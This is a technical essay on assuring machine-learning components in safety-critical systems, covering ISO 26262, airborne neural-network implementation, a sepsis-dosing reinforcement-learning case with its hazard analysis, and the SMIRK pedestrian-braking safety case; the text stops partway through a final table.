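Coverage is one of the 75 techniques that Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted in the software part of the vehicle standard ISO 26262 (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017). They sorted the 34 techniques for individual software units by whether engineers could use each one on a learned component unchanged, after adaptation or not at all.

About 40 percent of the techniques did not apply at all. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a neural network. Walk-throughs need adaptation because people can't read a network line by line. Boundary value analysis carries over unchanged because testers can do it without looking inside the component. Many of the techniques that the standard highly recommends also carried over, but mostly at the lower automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A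 for the lowest risk to D for the highest.

Salay and Czarnecki then did a more detailed review and counted 83 methods. They identified two obstacles: nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and people cannot interpret the network that recognises one. They measured the effect as the weighted share of methods that engineers could still use, averaged over the four ASILs, with highly recommended methods counting twice as much as recommended ones.

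| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but a component nobody can interpret | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, a combination the published calculation does not include. A method remains usable only if neither obstacle rules it out, so the usable share is at most 26 percent for verification methods and 52 percent for testing methods.

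Their first remedy is to ask whether the project needs machine learning at all. If engineers can specify a function completely, they should program it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" requires learning, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" may not, because ranging sensors and ordinary signal processing can do the job. Where learning is necessary, engineers should write down the strongest partial specification they can, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall. They can use such a rule in training, in testing or as a check during operation. But a child waving from a tall parent's shoulders might reach above 8 feet, and a filter based on the rule would then discard a real detection.

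The middle column of the table below gives Salay and Czarnecki's verdicts on the trained network. The right-hand column covers the inference program, which they did not assess separately.

| Technique | Trained network | Inference program |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Mostly irrelevant, though some may help people interpret the model | Apply in full |
| Design rules, such as no recursion | Do not apply | Apply in full |
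| Walk-through and inspection | Only if people can interpret the model | Apply in full |
| Tests based on requirements | As far as the partial specification goes | Apply to scaling, limits and interfaces |
| Fault injection | Applies, for example by changing weights at random | Applies |
| Structural coverage | Needs a substitute measure | Easy to achieve, but weak evidence about the network |
| Back-to-back comparison of model and code | Does not apply | Applies, with the trained network as the model |

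The last row is now the most outdated. Salay and Czarnecki gave no reason for rejecting back-to-back comparison, in which testers give a model and the code derived from it the same inputs and compare the outputs. A team that trains a network in one program and runs it in another has both a model and code to compare, and the recent aviation work depends on this test.

In 2017, Salay and colleagues had already recommended that the standard describe techniques by their intent instead of their details. For example, it might call for accepted ways of making an implementation clearer instead of banning repeated variable names. That would allow learned components, but assessors would have to judge whether a new technique serves the same intent.

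### From trained network to flight computer

Helicopters have no weight sensor, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic sum of airframe, crew, fuel and payload. Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA built a network that estimates the weight at take-off. Its inputs are 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. They assumed that the system's safety analysis would require software level C, two levels below the most demanding.

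The usual aviation software process starts from high-level requirements, and the team found it unclear how these should relate to the requirements on a learned component, so it treated the two as the same. One requirement, for instance, limits the mean error to 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight. In York's model, this is where work passes from the ML layer to the software layer.

Programmers need an exact description of what the trained network computes. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail, each adding to the one before it.

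| Level | What the description adds | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical functions | It fixes which operations the network performs, but on ideal numbers |
| 1 | The number format and what happens on overflow | The largest 8-bit integer is 127, so 127 + 1 needs a rule |
| 2 | The order of operations | With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1 |
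| 3 | The use of the hardware, including rounding | A processor that multiplies and adds in one step rounds once instead of twice |

ONNX roughly meets level 0, although the definitions of some operators lack critical details. It falls short of level 1 because it does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format.

The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is trying to close these gaps with a stricter version of the format. Jenn presented the group's aims and first results in *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference on electronic design. Critical Software, a member company, lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among the other members and announced that two papers from the work had been accepted for 2026 conferences. The code accompanying *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* includes formal verification for only a limited subset of operators, so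 a complete verified set will take more work.

Valot, who co-wrote the SONNX proposal, and the rest of the 2026 team raise two objections to it. They call the format proprietary and little used, and they expect its rigid definitions to prevent optimisation for particular hardware. "Proprietary" seems the wrong word for a format developed by a working group within the ONNX community. The objection about optimisation is stronger, because a fixed order of operations leaves a compiler less freedom. For their own network, the team kept ordinary ONNX as the handover format and defined the algorithm separately in Scade, a modelling tool that generates C.

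In 2025, Valot and colleagues used two open-source tools, onnx2c and ACETONE, to generate C code for a simple network that computes aircraft loads. Neither tool supported the weight estimator's recurrent layers, which carry information from one time step to the next, so the team modelled those by hand in Scade. In the 2026 version, reviewers inspect the Scade model against the ONNX description. Scade's qualified code generator cannot detect a mistake that both the modeller and the reviewers overlook.

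More tools are becoming available. emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026) announces a tool that generates C code that allocates no memory while running and has a fixed memory layout. DATE's *Performance first, trust later?* describes Eclipse Aidge, a toolchain that uses ACETONE to support traceability and analysis of worst-case running time. Both sources are promoting the tools they describe, and neither reports a certified product.

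**Bounded numbers, memory and time.** The team also changed the network itself. The original recurrent layers used an exponential function, which is slow to compute, and another function with no upper limit. The new version replaces both with a clamp:

clamp(x) = max(0, min(1, x))

Any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. Developers can then calculate the range of every intermediate result and show that none overflows its number format. The change also alters what the network computes, so developers may have to train it further to restore its accuracy. The parameters are stored in a separate file of fixed-size arrays, and the program verifies a checksum at power-on to detect corruption.

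The network had to finish within 1 millisecond. Its loops have fixed lengths and both outcomes of each clamp take similar time, so the code does nearly the same work for every input. This simple structure helps with timing, although it makes branch coverage uninformative. The team measured the speed on two processors suitable for aircraft and found no difficulty with timing. But they left the worst-case calculation, which must allow for delays from memory caches and other processor cores, to a full development project. Their measurements therefore do not establish that the program always meets the limit.

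**A comparison with the original.** Engineers could repeat every accuracy test on the flight computer. In 2025, Valot and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, which works out how far the deployed network may differ from the trained one before it breaks a requirement. If no output differs by more than ε, then for the mean error

error(deployed) ≤ error(trained) + ε

The earlier weight estimator had a mean error of 0.053 on a normalised scale, against a limit of 0.07, so each output could differ by up to 0.017. Other accuracy measures had smaller margins, the smallest being 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, the C code on the flight processor never differed by more than 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of that margin.

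Among the coarser number formats tested on the weight estimator, 16-bit and 14-bit integers passed, while 12-bit integers, 10-bit integers and BF16, a shortened floating-point format, failed. For the aircraft-load network, the published table lists BF16 and 14-bit integers as failures with a maximum error of 0.01, although the limit was 0.015. The printed errors do not support those verdicts, though they may have been rounded down.

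In 2026, Valot and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the deployed network to match the trained one bit for bit. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format did so on the test data. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and matched once the engineers disabled it. The trained network's mean error was 1.9 percent of maximum take-off weight. Because the match was exact, the team could claim the same accuracy for the deployed version without measuring it again.

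An exact copy reproduces the network's mistakes, so the comparison can reveal only errors introduced after training. The comparison also covers only the inputs that testers try. Valot and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the data used to test accuracy may not be the right inputs for finding rounding errors. They suggest choosing inputs for that purpose and setting a limit on the probability that a difference exceeds ε, but leave a sound proof to future research.

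## A worked example: dosing advice for sepsis patients

McDermid and Jia illustrated their model with software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for an estimated one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the best doses are still uncertain. McDermid and Jia took the technical work from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) and arranged it in three layers.

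### Learning doses from old records

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. The usual mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

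In the sepsis software, the state consists of 47 facts about a patient, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs received. The action is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The agent could not experiment on patients, so Jia and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of US hospital records. It could learn only from doctors' past choices and what followed them. The reward was +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not, with smaller adjustments along the way for signs of organ failure. Jia and colleagues used the records of 20,938 patients for training, 2,149 for tuning and 2,160 for testing.

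The algorithm is a double deep Q-network. A neural network with parameters θ estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards a target:

Q_target = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The action a* is the one with the highest value in the next state, as estimated by the current network. An older copy of the network, with parameters θ′, is then used to evaluate a*. Separating selection from evaluation makes training more stable.

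The agent chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 possible actions. Vasopressor levels are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min), and the median dose in each range represents every dose in that range.

| Vasopressor level | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002 to 0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 to 0.2 | 0.135 |
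| 3 | 0.201 to 0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 1.005 | 0.786 |

### One hazard and four requirements

Jia and colleagues first trained a policy much like one that other researchers had published. For each test patient, they looked for the largest change in vasopressor dose from one step to the next. The policy jumped between no vasopressor and the highest level in a single step in 35 percent of patients, while the doctors had done this in 2.6 percent.

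Such jumps are dangerous because the body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes. A sudden drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can cause very high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. McDermid and Jia therefore defined the hazard as a sudden change in vasopressor dosage and set the limit for a single step at 0.75 mcg/kg/min.

They analysed the hazard with a bow-tie diagram, which puts the hazard in the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The immediate cause is that the system recommends a sudden change in dose. Three further causes lie behind it, one for each layer of the safety model. Each of the four causes has its own DSR.

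| Requirement | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DSR0: bring the rate of changes above 0.75 closer to the clinicians' rate | The system recommends a sudden change | Test results |
| DSR1: identify hazards, causes and safety constraints accurately | Analysts derived too few constraints (system layer) | Assumed |
| DSR2: (a) meet the ML lifecycle desiderata and (b) satisfy the safety constraints | Development was not thorough enough (ML layer) | (a) Development log; (b) test results before and after retraining |
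| DSR3: avoid implementation defects that could cause unintended behaviour | The code contains defects (software layer) | Log from the analysis tool Pylint |

### Retraining the agent

Jia and colleagues made two changes. First, they added to the state how much the vasopressor dose had changed since the previous one. Without this, the agent could not directly learn that the same dose can be dangerous if it is a large jump from the previous one, even if it would be safe as a small adjustment.

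The second was a penalty in the loss function, which the paper calls a cost function:

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

The first term is the average squared error of the estimates. The second, which comes from the earlier model, penalizes Q-values beyond ±20. The third is a new penalty, weighted by λ₂ and based on V_change, the recommended vasopressor dose minus the dose in the previous step.

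A jump from level 0 to level 4 is a change of 0.786, so it incurs a penalty of 0.036λ₂. A jump from level 1 to level 4 is only 5 percent smaller, at 0.746, but incurs none. Using medians also means that some large changes go unpenalized. For example, an actual increase from 0.201 to 1.005 exceeds the limit, but the software treats it as a move from level 3 to level 4, a change of 0.516.

As printed, the new term may have little effect on training. Training adjusts θ in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. A small step rarely changes which dose has the highest Q-value, so V_change usually stays the same and the penalty doesn't affect the direction of the step. Jia and colleagues also describe the term as a penalty on the Q-values themselves, and their public code may implement it differently from the printed formula. An assessor would need to check whether the term has an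 effect, because Jia and colleagues introduced it together with the extra state variable and reported only the combined result, so the extra variable could account for the whole improvement.

| Measure on the test patients | Clinicians | First policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a sudden change | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
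| Estimated value (average discounted reward) | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

Retraining reduced the number of patients with a sudden change by 77.5 percent, but the modified policy's rate is still three times the clinicians'. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 2,160 patients. The modified policy also lost about three quarters of the first policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians, although that estimate is open to doubt.

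### What an assessor would question

DSR0 sets no threshold, and even a fall from 35 to 34 percent would have brought the policy closer to the clinicians' rate. If DSR0 had required the policy to match that rate, the modified policy would have failed, with 170 patients when at most 57 would have been allowed. McDermid and Jia call the modified policy "much safer", which is a fair comparison with the old one but does not establish that it is safe enough.

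The measure needs refining because it counts a patient with ten dangerous jumps the same as a patient with one. The test also uses states that resulted from the doctors' treatment. If doctors had followed the policy's advice, later states would have been different, and the number of jumps might have been too.

The length of a step also matters. Sun and Tang report in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that most studies of this kind group patient data into four-hour steps. If York's data do the same, a dose that a nurse raised gradually over four hours might appear in the record as one sudden change. This may explain some of the clinicians' 57 cases.

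McDermid and Jia also count the improvement as evidence for the wrong requirement. They write that it supports DSR1 "and hence DSR0", but DSR1 is about identifying hazards accurately. A policy that obeys a constraint is evidence for DSR2(b), where they also cite these results. The 35 percent figure has some bearing on DSR1 because it revealed a real hazard, but the later fall to 7.87 percent is not evidence about hazards that nobody looked for. Counting that fall towards DSR1 makes it look as if experiments supported a requirement that they had simply assumed was met.

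They say they used a single hazard, chosen from medical knowledge, to keep the example short. The example shows how a requirement passes between layers, but a safety case for the software would need the rest of the analysis.

An assessor might also ask why the team relied on retraining. The previous and recommended doses are both known, so a few lines of conventional code could block any change above 0.75 until the doctor confirms it. This runtime monitor would catch all 170 cases without a model of sepsis. The doctor could make a large change in an emergency, and retraining would still be useful for reducing the number of interruptions.

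### What a clean Pylint report establishes

The evidence for DSR3 comes from running Pylint on the project's Python code. Pylint sorts its messages into breaches of coding convention (C), suggestions for restructuring (R), warnings (W), likely bugs (E) and fatal problems that stop the analysis (F). It also gives the code a score out of 10. McDermid and Jia include part of a log from one stage of development and a rating that tracks the code's improvement.

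The paper's criterion is that no Pylint E messages remain. It doesn't require a perfect score, because Pylint also flags many harmless style issues. Ideally, someone also reviews the other messages and decides which matter. For example, some R messages point to code that is hard to test, which weakens the test results that support DSR2.

A log with no E messages is evidence that the code has none of the obvious mistakes Pylint recognises, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. DSR3 is much broader, covering any defect that could cause unintended behaviour. Like other general-purpose analysers, Pylint is unlikely to flag a penalty that has no effect on training, or a script that subtracts the wrong patient's previous dose. It also would not normally detect that a divisor calculated from patient data could be zero, although McDermid and Jia give division by zero as their example of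 a defect at this layer.

Small tests with known answers would be stronger evidence. A programmer could feed in a patient whose dose jumps from level 0 to level 4, confirm that the penalty is 0.036λ₂, and then check that this penalty changes the network's parameters. The TensorFlow library would need separate evidence.

### The fuller analysis of 2021

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) supplied much of the missing hazard analysis. Two safety engineers, two ML engineers and an intensive care consultant began by mapping how a hospital would use the software. A doctor records a dose, sees the agent's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. This unusual order lets researchers measure how often the agent changes a doctor's mind, and so judge whether doctors defer to it too readily.

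The team applied the SHARD guidewords to vasopressor treatment and found six hazards:

- no vasopressor
- an unnecessary vasopressor
- the wrong vasopressor
- the wrong dose
- a sudden change of dose
- a delay

They left out "early" because researchers still disagree about whether earlier treatment helps.

The analysis lists 19 possible causes of the sudden change. Six arise when a nurse gives the drug, such as a kinked line or a failed pump, and three when the doctor makes the final decision. Five come from the design and training of the agent, and another five from bad input data, such as test results that belong to a different patient. The 2020 bow-tie could include only causes within the software project. The 2021 version links two bow-ties, one for the agent's recommendation and one for the dose the patient receives. It also adds barriers that can interrupt each path, such as an alarm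 on the pump or a nurse who questions the order.

The new requirements, R0 to R5, are still hard to test. R0 says that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice", again without a number. The team concluded that the modified policy met it, with 8 percent of patients against the clinicians' 3 percent. (The journal version counts 60 clinician cases instead of 57 and doesn't explain the difference.) The other five requirements support R0:

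| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| R1 | Sufficient information in the state to control sudden changes |
| R2 | An appropriate reward function |
| R3 | An appropriate cost function that penalises hazardous behaviour |
| R4 | Settings tuned on the validation data |
| R5 | Patients selected by recognised criteria for sepsis |

The team reported that the first policy satisfied R1 to R5, but the policy produced sudden changes in 35 percent of patients. The supporting requirements used words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", so the team could mark them as met even though the policy failed the main requirement, R0. The team recognised that it had to test R0 directly, and that test exposed the problem.

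One barrier in the second bow-tie is interpretability, which should help the doctor spot bad advice. To assess it, the team trained simpler models to imitate the policy and ranked the facts that influenced them. An overall score for organ failure came first, which makes medical sense. But these models predicted only whether the policy recommended any vasopressor, not the dose, so they can't help a doctor recognise a sudden change in dose. The ranking also covers all patients together, while a doctor needs an explanation of one recommendation.

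### The AI Clinician study

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied York's AMLAS method to the AI Clinician, an earlier reinforcement learning system that recommends the same two kinds of treatment. They used expert opinion and medical literature to define four unsafe scenarios. The table shows how often clinicians acted unsafely when the patient's condition made each scenario possible. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

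| Scenario | Decisions at risk | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| A: low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: high blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, but no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D: normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

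Of 984,269 recorded clinician decisions, 21,489 (2.2 percent) were unsafe. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 unsafe decisions. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a value they chose by trial and error, and the retrained version would have made 18,929.

Festor and colleagues report that the retrained AI Clinician made 12 percent fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians. More than half of that difference existed before retraining, which reduced the AI Clinician's unsafe decisions by only about 6 percent. The counts also come from the training data, whereas AMLAS calls for verification on data the developers have not used. Festor and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and say they did not address data management or testing in the field.

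The comparison with clinicians is the least certain part. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when patients had less organ failure, so some may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Others may have had reasons the analysis didn't take into account. For instance, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly.

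A sudden change of dose is not among the four scenarios, even though Jia worked on both projects and York had already published its analysis. Two expert groups studied nearly the same task with the same database but chose different hazards to control. Each may have had good reasons; Festor and colleagues, for example, set out to cover overdosing and underdosing. But a developer who followed only one of the studies would have left out a hazard that the other group considered important, which is why the assumption behind DSR1 matters.

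### Judging a treatment policy by old records

York's 2020 technical paper and the AI Clinician study also estimate how well patients would do under a policy that nobody has used. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. One common method gives each past patient a weight that depends on how closely the treatment they received matches the new policy:

w = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_doc(a₁|s₁) × π_new(a₂|s₂)/π_doc(a₂|s₂) × …

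Each fraction is the chance that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the chance that doctors would choose it. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, one mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero. If doctors agree with the policy 80 percent of the time, independently at each of ten steps, about 11 percent of patients would match throughout, or 232 of York's 2,160. At 50 percent agreement, only two patients would match, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether they survived. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which proposes another sepsis system, warns that this method gives highly variable results when the new policy differs substantially from the doctors'.

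In 2020, Jia and colleagues used the main alternative, which is to fit a model of how patients respond to treatment and calculate the policy's reward inside that model. This avoids discarding patients, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the model. The clinicians' 7.16 is an average over recorded treatment, while the 10.9 and 8.07 depend on the fitted model, so an error in the model could produce a false advantage. A policy optimised for estimated reward is also likely to favour treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes this tendency as a drift towards treatments "the records cannot verify".

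Both of York's 2020 policies also passed a simpler check, in which mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies were valid, but differences in how ill the patients were could also explain it. Mildly ill patients needed no vasopressor, so doctors and software would often agree about them, and most would have survived anyway.

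Missing information makes this problem worse. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that their records only partly capture. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives an example. Guidelines call for increasing vasopressors when blood pressure stays too low, but doctors often stop them when a dying patient moves to comfort care. The records have no label for that decision, so an agent may learn to withdraw vasopressors from very sick patients whom doctors are still trying to save.

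Both the York and AI Clinician teams tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some remained in their data. If the same happened in York's data, some of the clinicians' 57 sudden changes may have been deliberate withdrawals. The clinicians' rate would then be too high as a target for patients in active treatment, and the modified policy would look even worse against a corrected rate.

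The results may also depend on details of the set-up. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* tested an algorithm closely related to York's on sepsis data and found that changes to the input features, time step, reward function or random starting values could significantly alter the learned policy. *Position* (2024), a critique based on more than 17,000 evaluation experiments with a sepsis dataset, found that learned policies sometimes did worse than random ones under particular measures and rewards. York's papers report one figure for each version of the policy, so readers cannot tell how much the 77.5 percent reduction would vary if the team repeated the training.

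Festor and colleagues argue that their results show little sign of a trade-off between safety and performance. The estimated value of their policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, but the second figure includes penalties that the first does not, so comparing them can't establish whether there is a trade-off. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that effectiveness and safety don't necessarily improve together. York's results are consistent with this, since the estimated value fell as the sudden changes became rarer.

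Despite these doubts, York's count of sudden changes is reasonable evidence of what the policy recommends for recorded patients, because it needs no prediction about survival. York's other main result, the claim that patients would do better under the policy than under their doctors, has much weaker support. In 2021, Jia and colleagues described their analysis as preparation for a clinical pilot and a randomised trial, neither of which they had carried out. Before a trial, a hospital could run the software in "silent mode", where nobody acts on its recommendations. This would show how often it recommends a sudden change for current patients, but only a trial in which doctors see the advice could show whether it helps patients.

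## The safety case and what happens when the model changes

Analysts, ML developers and programmers each produce evidence for a different claim. The safety case has to join these claims into one argument about the whole system that still holds when the developers retrain the model.

### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents a safety case as a tree. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how narrower goals support a broader one, and a solution is a piece of evidence at the end of a branch. Engineers also attach the context in which a goal applies and any assumptions they have not proved. A small argument for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, written as an outline, might look like this:

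- Goal 1: The brake is acceptably safe in its operating domain.
  - Context: Country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h.
  - Assumption: The driver is watching the road and can also brake.
  - Strategy: Argue separately for each layer of work.
    - Goal 2 (system layer): A brake that meets every DSR keeps the risk from each hazard tolerable.
      - Solutions: hazard analysis; measured braking distances.
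    - Goal 3 (ML layer): The detector meets its DSRs for every kind of pedestrian in the domain.
      - Solutions: data report; independent test results for each kind of pedestrian.
    - Goal 4 (software layer): No code defect invalidates the tests or changes the detector's output in the car.
      - Solutions: static analysis log; comparison of the trained and deployed networks.

A tidy GSN diagram can still contain a poor argument. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) repeat Leveson's criticism that GSN gives little help in judging whether evidence is sufficient. They add that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

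### The SMIRK safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built an emergency brake in a driving simulator and published its code, its data and a safety case for its learned component. The safety case follows York's AMLAS method and draws on 34 documents and other items.

SMIRK's radar first looks for an object that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK rejects it. Finally, hand-written rules check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is on the ground.

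To keep the operating domain as simple as possible, the team limited it to a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. It identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). Missing a pedestrian would be more severe, but the driver could still brake. Nobody could counteract a needless emergency stop.

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The table gives the main results.

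| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pedestrian in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss the pedestrian in no more than 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| No more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| No more than one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | 99.9% | 97.7% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and it took at most 51.6 milliseconds to process an image. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all the requirements.

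They then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. SMIRK started braking for every pedestrian and never for a shape, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. The car slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres a second before one collision, but only from 16 to 15.99 before the other.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence has limits. The simulator had only eight human figures and little variety in the background, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks or interactions with the car's other safety systems. The researchers wrote SMIRK in Python, which they would not use in a real car, and they warn against ever putting SMIRK in one.

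### What an assessor would find

An assessor would start with the assumptions in the SMIRK safety case. One explicit assumption is that the team gave the learned component the right safety requirements. The case also depends on the radar, because SMIRK does not check the camera image until the radar reports an object. The requirements on the network therefore don't cover a person whom the radar misses. A safety case for the whole car would need separate evidence about the radar, and a simulation that gives every person the same radar signature would provide very little.

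Next, the assessor would check that each piece of evidence is relevant to its claim. McDermid and Jia's sepsis example fails this check because they counted a test result as evidence for the hazard analysis. In SMIRK's system tests, the car passed if it started to brake, so both collisions counted as passes. These results are reasonable evidence that SMIRK reacts to pedestrians, but not that it protects them.

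The faster collision also needs an explanation. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, so the gap would have taken about a second to close. Yet the car lost almost no speed, even though it braked as soon as the radar raised the alarm. Either the alarm came late or the brakes took effect late, and the same delay could matter in other scenarios.

Published counter-evidence can still be hard to see. The anomaly detector brought false positives below the limit but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved the same figure, a male road worker. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the detector probably classed him as an anomaly.

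Because the three human figures in the test data appear about equally often, the published counts imply that SMIRK missed the road worker in roughly 9 percent of images within 50 metres, above the 7 percent limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2 percent does not show this, and Borg and colleagues examined children, rather than the road worker, as the most troublesome group. The problem could be worse in operation, because once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it ignores that object from then on. SMIRK braked in all four of the main scenarios with the road worker, but four are too few to dismiss the concern.

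For consecutive images, the specification requires success in 99 percent of sequences, but the results table uses a threshold of 97 percent. SMIRK scored 97.7 percent with the anomaly detector, which meets the threshold in the table but not the one in the specification. The paper does not explain the difference.

Evidence for the software layer is thin. The developers maintained unit tests, but the paper doesn't describe them, and both networks depend on third-party libraries. If a team rewrote SMIRK in C, cleared every analysis warning and proved that the deployed networks matched the trained ones, the software branch would be much stronger, but the car would miss the road worker just as often.

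If an assessor is 99 percent confident in goals 2 and 4 but only 60 percent confident in goal 3, confidence that all three hold cannot exceed 60 percent. Raising confidence in goal 4 to 99.9 percent would not change that limit.

### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and accept it too easily. SMIRK's safety case is unusually transparent, but it still doesn't discuss the road worker.

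Bloomfield and Rushby respond in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) by making the search for objections part of the method. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, a case contains "defeaters", which are specific reasons why any of these might be wrong. The people writing the case look for defeaters and can build a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion. They also justify individual steps with side claims, for example that the list of requirements is complete.

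For SMIRK, a defeater might be "the anomaly detector rejects people wearing clothes that are missing from the training data". The team could refute it with tests, change the system, or openly accept the remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a procedure in which, if an investigation upholds a defeater, the affected part of the argument counts as unsupported. Goal 3 would then fail until someone dealt with the problem.

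Some doubts remain after any investigation. They may concern the evidence, the reasoning or, for a car, a future environment that its developers cannot control. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to review these doubts and decide whether they are acceptable.

Measuring the remaining doubt is difficult. One proposal counts resolved defeaters, so 8|10 means the team has resolved eight out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the measure does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team could improve 8|10 to 18|20 by listing and resolving ten trivial defeaters, even if the two still unresolved were serious.

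Chen and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a self-driving system from the British company Wayve, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. They divided the work into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars in service. For each stage, they considered people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment, with a separate check on the quality of each. This gives at least 150 smaller cases, which they record in spreadsheets.

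The scheme helps a company notice a missing stage or role, but most of the published evidence concerns process. For instance, a test manager's CV supports the claim that the manager is suitable, and an audit report supports the claim that a monitoring method is appropriate. The published tables contain no driving results and no defeaters. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their quality checks are only qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

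The reply to the confirmation bias objection is therefore sound in principle, but it depends on who searches for defeaters. A form with a space for them will not help much if only the people who wrote the safety case fill it in. A separate reviewer with access to the raw results is more likely to find defeaters, and SMIRK's published counts make that kind of review possible.

### A retraining, week by week

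Suppose a carmaker sells cars with a braking system like SMIRK and receives new images from them every week. The developers add pictures of road workers to the training data and retrain both networks, without changing the code, the camera or the operating domain.

| Layer | Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
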